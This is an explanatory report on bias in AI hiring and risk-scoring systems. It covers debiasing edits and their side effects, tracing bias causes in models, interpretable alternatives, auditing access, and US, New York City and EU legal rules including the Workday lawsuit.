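Whether an edit works in a new setting seems to depend on the model. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), an edit learned from university admissions reduced a Gemma model's bias in hiring by 63%. The same approach did not meaningfully reduce Llama 3.2's bias in new settings. Karvonen and Marks, who used larger models, got better results, but it isn't clear whether model size or the method made the difference.

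Anderson and colleagues tested the idea again in November 2026. They learned four edits for race, two from the COMPAS records and two from the infection data, and tried each on both datasets. The effect of race on the predictions fell in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, an edit learned from COMPAS increased the effect on COMPAS. To learn that edit, the researchers changed only each defendant's recorded race. They suspect it failed because other features, such as prior offences, are strongly correlated with race. Even where the edits worked, they mainly reduced the direct effect of race, while its influence through correlated features often stayed the same.

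An edit learned from too narrow a set of examples can miss closely related cases. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that drew carpenters as men. When the researchers tried to correct this with a gender direction taken only from the word "mechanic", 96% of the carpenters were still men. A direction taken from four varied occupations brought the split much closer to even.

Edits can also damage a model's other abilities. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (October 2026), Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues searched four older models for the connections that made them write more positively about "us" than about "them". Replacing the activations on those connections reduced the bias more than replacing them on random connections, but it also substantially lowered the models' scores on grammar, common sense and predicting ordinary text. The important connections also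 changed after further training, even on the works of Shakespeare, so a developer who updates a model would have to find them again.

Reducing one bias can increase another. Chand and colleagues made 160 attempts to reduce a single kind of stereotype, using ten models and four methods, two of which remove a direction. They scored each model on fairness and coherence combined. The score for the targeted stereotype improved significantly in only 20.6% of attempts, while scores for other kinds of stereotype got significantly worse in 31.5% of checks. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and the smaller ones lost more coherence, so larger models may do better.

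*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured, in three models, how pushing the model towards one behaviour affects 67 behaviours. The similarity between two behaviours' directions explained at most 23% of the interference between them. The paper's forecasting method predicted interference much better, so developers may eventually be able to check for likely harm before they edit a model.

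*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) successfully used a similar edit to reduce dialect bias in six models. The edit outperformed both prompting and fine-tuning on every measure of bias, and largely preserved the models' fluency in standard English. However, one measure fell by only 7% to 21%, so most of that gap remained.

### Working out the cause

A developer can see which term in a short formula produces a bias, but has to infer the cause of an opaque model's bias from experiments, and several causes may fit the results. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) went further than most studies in tracing a cause. Among the 29 models tested, those with post-training chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often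 than others.

The researchers then looked inside Olmo 3, whose training data are public. By the last layer, post-training had shifted the effect of being a woman or Black towards hiring, and the effect of being disabled slightly against it. In the safety-related part of the post-training data, texts arguing for the equal standing of disabled people were 34% less common than similar texts about gender and 40% less common than those about race.

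The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only three groups, which could differ for many other reasons. To confirm it, researchers would have to retrain the model with more text about disability and see whether the penalty shrank. The result also shows that an edit can miss a bias, since removing the directions for race and sex would not have helped disabled applicants.

These methods all require access to the model's weights. Karvonen and Marks showed that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were biased, but they could edit only the four open models. An employer who buys access to a commercial model can change the prompt or switch suppliers, but otherwise has to wait for the developer to fix the model.

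### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should avoid this problem by not using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin argued that explanations of such models can't be fully trusted. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model on 90% of defendants, it misdescribes how the model treats the other 10%, and a defendant has no way to know which group they are in.

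Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which can draw on more than 130 pieces of information and whose formula is secret. An algorithm that searches for short lists of rules produced this alternative from the Florida records:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
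- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check them by hand and spot a mistake in the record, and anyone who objects to the use of a defendant's sex can see that the rules include it.

Being readable doesn't make the rules fair. Reading them shows which inputs they use, but not whether arrests are a good stand-in for crime.

Rudin argues that for tables with meaningful columns, such as age and prior offences, simple models are usually about as accurate as complex ones once someone has prepared the data well. When many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely, though not certain, to be simple, which is a good reason to look for one. A simple model can match a complex one's average accuracy and still be less accurate for a small group, so the employer or court would need to compare accuracy within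 each group before switching.

Neural networks can be made partly readable. Anderson and colleagues describe a 2026 design by Panyi Dong and Zhiyu Quan for tabular data, in which one set of internal numbers directly shows how strongly the features depend on one another. On bank fraud and insurance data, the design did well on fairness and lost little accuracy, though Dong and Quan don't claim to have proved that it removes the causal influence of a protected attribute.

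Rudin's case for interpretable models is weakest with text, images and sound, which don't come as tables with meaningful columns. No short list of rules can classify an X-ray from its pixels. Rudin and colleagues have built image classifiers that explain a decision by showing similar parts of training pictures, but the network still learns for itself what counts as similar.

An employer could have a language model extract each applicant's qualifications and years of experience from their résumé, then apply a published rule to those facts. Applicants could read the rule and correct any errors in the facts. But the language model might still describe the same job as "led a team" for one name and "supported a team" for another, so the employer would need to run paired tests on the extraction step.

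## Is an opaque model harder to hold to account than a biased person?

An applicant who suspects discrimination usually can't see how a hiring model works, but can't see what a recruiter is thinking either. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved, provided the law makes firms keep the right records. They had in mind models that a firm trains for one purpose, such as predicting which salespeople will sell most. The argument works well for those models, but only partly for general-purpose language models.

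### Why people's motives are hard to prove

People accused of discrimination may lie, and they may not know why they decided as they did. In experiments by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. Afterwards, the participants insisted that the other people had made no difference, no matter how the researchers asked. A manager who explains a decision by saying that a woman didn't seem like a good worker could be just as mistaken about its cause.

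A court can't rerun a manager's decision with the applicant's sex changed. It can compare the people a firm hired with those it turned down, but a firm that hired ten people in five years, based on 20 relevant qualifications, will have too few similar applicants to compare. Larger studies can show that discrimination exists. When researchers sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, those with white-sounding names got 50% more calls than those with Black-sounding names. But that result can't establish which employers discriminated, or why one of them rejected a particular person.

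The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). A Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer presented statistics showing that courts imposed the death penalty more often when the offender was Black and the victim white, but the Court required him to prove discrimination in his own case.

### What an investigator can examine in an algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which produces the screener from past data. People choose the trainer's target, its inputs and its examples, and a firm can store all of these. The researchers accept that reading the code won't reveal what the screener will do, but an investigator can run it instead. Given full access, the investigator could:

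- change one characteristic of an applicant and see whether the decision changes;
- compare the firm's target with others it had data on, and its inputs with those that similar firms use;
- compare the training examples with the full pool of past applicants;
- train a second model on the same data, to see whether the firm's own was suspiciously inaccurate;
- train on invented records in which Black workers are more productive, and check whether the resulting screener still prefers white ones.

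The choice of target can also expose a false excuse. Suppose a firm says it trained its model to predict attendance because it values attendance most. If its performance reviews and promotions have rewarded sales for years, they contradict that claim.

With this kind of access, the researchers in the health-cost study could trace the software's racial gap to what it was built to predict, but they couldn't tell from the same records why the doctors who reviewed patients did so little to correct the gap.

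### Dividing a gap between its sources

Kleinberg and colleagues also give an equation for dividing up a gap in scores. For any quantity v, let D(v) be its average in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. Then

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

Here f is a person's true productivity, g is the outcome that the firm chose as its target, h is the best possible prediction of g from the inputs the firm collected, and t is the score from the model it actually trained. Suppose a firm uses managers' ratings as its target, and the two groups are the same size:

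| Quantity | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Gap | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True productivity (f) | 60 | 58 | 2 | 2, from structural disadvantage |
| Managers' ratings (g) | 62 | 55 | 7 | +5, from the target |
| Best prediction from the inputs (h) | 61.5 | 55.5 | 6 | −1, from the inputs |
| The firm's model (t) | 63 | 54 | 9 | +3, from training |

The first row shows the difference that would remain if the firm knew everyone's true productivity, perhaps because one group went to worse schools. The firm's choices account for the other seven points. One of the changes is negative, so a harmless-looking total could hide a badly chosen target whose effect is offset by the other choices.

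The equation always balances, because everything on the right cancels except D(t), but its terms are hard to measure. Firms seldom record true productivity, so an investigator can often show that the ratings differ by seven points but not how much of the difference comes from the managers' prejudice. The investigator also has to know which group each person belongs to. And the equation breaks down the gap in average scores, which may differ from the gap in hiring rates.

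### The records this requires

None of this works unless firms keep the records and let investigators experiment with them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require both, and warn that discrimination could otherwise become even harder to detect than it is now. Companies that sell algorithms to public agencies, for example, have a commercial reason to keep the details secret.

The researchers also limit their argument to systems whose training data, trainer and screener are "fixed, stored objects". Web search and online advertising systems are retrained so often that nobody may be able to reconstruct the version that made a particular decision. Legislators could require companies to store more, at a cost. After the 2008 financial crisis, a US law required firms to keep a record of every transaction in the $400 trillion market for swaps, a type of financial contract.

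### How far the argument applies to language models

An employer who asks a language model which applicants to interview states the goal only in a prompt and hasn't trained the model. An investigator can read that goal but can't assume that training made the model good at pursuing it. Kleinberg and colleagues reasoned that an algorithm has no ulterior motive because it only predicts its stated outcome. Nobody trained the language model to predict a stated hiring outcome, so the equation above has no g or h, and the investigator can measure only the total gap.

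The training data are usually secret as well. Even when developers publish the data, as with Olmo 3, there is so much that finding the cause of a bias takes further experiments. The inputs are harder to list too, since a résumé can contain almost anything, including the applicant's name.

The system that made a decision may also no longer exist, because suppliers replace their models and employers rewrite their prompts. In the hiring experiment with Meta's details, changing the prompt greatly widened the racial gap. A test of this year's model and prompt may therefore be poor evidence about a rejection last year.

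The main advantage a model still has over a person is that investigators can rerun its decisions. If the employer has saved the application, the prompt and the settings, and the supplier still offers the same version of the model, an investigator can change the applicant's name and repeat the decision thousands of times. If the employer logs the model's recommendations, investigators can also see when a recruiter overrode one.

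A language model's written explanations add little to this, because they often leave out what changed the decision. If the records exist, it should be easier to prove that a language model treats two groups differently than to prove the same about a manager, but proving why is probably not much easier unless the developer lets others examine the training data.

### What each kind of access can establish

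Auditors can have access to a model's answers, its weights, its training materials or the employer's records, and each answers different questions:

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether changing a detail changes the decision, for the version and prompts tested | The cause, and how the model behaves with other prompts |
| Weights | The same on a copy that can't change, plus which internal signals affect the decision | Which training choice produced those signals |
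| Training data, code and target | Whether groups were missing, labels were prejudiced or the target was a poor stand-in | How employers used the finished model |
| The employer's records | Whom the model scored, with what prompt and settings, and what recruiters did next | Why the model gave those scores |

An auditor can't prove what caused a bias from the training materials alone. The auditor may have to retrain the model with one choice changed, which takes little computing for a model trained on a short table of borrowers but an enormous amount for a large language model. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes much less, but would miss biases from pretraining.

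Applicants who sue may need the employer's records most, because they have to show that the software assessed them at all, and they can't show that even with unlimited access to the model's weights.

### What the law requires someone to show

A rule can ask why a decision went against someone, how groups fared, or only whether a company carried out certain checks. The main rules that bear on hiring software differ on this:

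| Rule | What someone has to show | Reasons or outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on disparate treatment | The employer treated someone worse because of a protected attribute | Reasons |
| US ban on unjustified disparate impact | A practice disadvantages a protected group; the employer must then justify it | Outcomes, then a justification for the practice |
| New York City's bias-audit law | An independent auditor has compared groups' results, and the employer has published a summary | Outcomes, but no particular result |
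| EU AI Act's high-risk rules | The provider has checked its data for bias, documented the system and allowed for human oversight | Mainly process, with a limited right to an explanation |

Disparate treatment can occur without hostility. An employer who prefers men because women have tended to leave sooner breaks the law even if that pattern is real. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that it should also be illegal for an algorithm to favour men because it finds that pattern in the data.

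*Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) points out that most algorithms in lending, medicine and criminal justice don't receive a person's race, so a search for direct effects of race will usually, and correctly, find none. But if a language model reads a person's name, a paired test can show that the name changed its decisions, though a court would still have to decide whether that counts as discrimination by the employer.

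### Measuring an unjustified effect

Disparate impact doesn't depend on motive. In the standard case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an electricity company required a high-school diploma for promotion. The Supreme Court found the rule unlawful because it excluded many Black employees and had little to do with the work. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that the job requires it, but under the main US law on job discrimination, a plaintiff can still win by proposing an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

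Algorithms can make that defence easier to judge. If one model would select workers who are 1% more productive than another's but would select 10% fewer minority applicants, the court can see both numbers, though it still has to decide whether the productivity gain is worth the harm.

Researchers often test for discrimination by comparing decisions after adjusting for every recorded fact about each person. In *Griggs*, comparing only people with the same level of education would have hidden the effect of the diploma rule. Jung and colleagues instead propose using all the available information to estimate how likely each person is to have the outcome that would justify the decision, then comparing groups at equal levels of risk. They also calculate how far errors in the estimates could change the result.

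They applied this to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police from 2008 to 2011. They fitted the risk estimates on the first two years and measured the gaps in the other two. Officers could frisk a person they suspected of carrying a weapon, and 1.7% of frisks found one.

| Adjustment | Extra frisks of Black and Hispanic pedestrians, compared with white ones |
|---|---|
| None | 13–14 points |
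| Every recorded fact | 3–4 points |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 15 points |

The usual method made the gap look small because it adjusted for factors such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but hardly predicted whether someone had a weapon. The gap at equal risk remained large even when the researchers allowed for an average error in their risk estimates of half the 1.7% rate.

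People made all of these decisions. The police had recorded each stop on a standard form, and those records were enough to measure the effect without knowing what any officer was thinking. So part of the advantage that Kleinberg and colleagues see in algorithms comes from keeping good records. The effect would be harder to measure in hiring, because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

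US federal agencies have moved away from disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give its enforcement low priority (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and workers can still bring their own cases.

### The Workday case

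The best-known such case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Workday sells recruitment software, and the plaintiffs allege that its AI features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, describes the suit as a test of whether companies that make such tools can be held responsible for discrimination. In 2024 the judge let the suit proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (Law360) reports that in June 2026 a judge also allowed claims under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there.

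More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. To belong to the group, each must show that the company's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings from 10 November 2026, in which Workday argues that there is no evidence of this for most of them. Workday says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It describes itself as a vendor that made none of the decisions.

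Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. If so, the plaintiffs can't yet use those data to calculate even the total gap between older and younger applicants.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. But people who join such a case have mostly been turned down, so their statements would look alike whether or not the features worked against older applicants. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants, by age, at both groups of employers.

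The court has not decided whether the software discriminates. It will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group. If they can't, each would have to sue individually, and a single applicant may struggle to obtain enough data to show a pattern.

### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently audited within the year before they use them. The auditor divides each group's selection rate, or its rate of above-average scores, by the highest group's rate. The law covers sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

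An employer can publish a ratio showing a large gap between groups and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although the figures might help someone sue under another one. The audit doesn't examine why the groups differ or whether the tool predicts performance. If the auditor pools results from different jobs, the audit also can't detect biases that cancel out across those jobs.

Few employers seem to have complied. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates on the websites of 391 employers. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools influence decisions enough for the law to apply, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the penalty at up to $1,500 per violation per day, but employers have had little reason to expect one. The New York State Comptroller reported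 in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Mills reports that since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. The applicant still has to prove discrimination, however.

### The EU's delayed rules

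The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants and credit scoring. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate steps to prevent them. Other articles require technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight.

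Those duties come close to the record-keeping that Kleinberg and colleagues asked for. Regulators can demand the documentation and the training data, and sometimes the source code. A person seriously affected by such a system can ask whoever used it to explain its role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation needn't fully describe how the model reached its output, which nobody could do for a language model. Developers of general-purpose models have a lighter duty to the public, which is to publish a summary of their training content.

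But the high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 29 May 2026, the EU's Council and Parliament adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for hiring and similar uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms the delay. One reason for it was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. By October 2026, they had published only one standard, on quality management.

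The delay doesn't change what the duties on data and oversight require, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The Act's separate transparency rules, which require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, took effect on 2 August 2026. Under these rules, a candidate should learn that an interviewer is a chatbot, but not how it ranks people. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the high-risk rules are excessive and that the EU has mainly given itself more time.

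Once Article 10 applies, a regulator who finds a gap between groups will be able to check how the provider looked for it and responded to it. The article sets no maximum gap, so the EU's separate laws against discrimination will still determine whether a remaining gap is unlawful.
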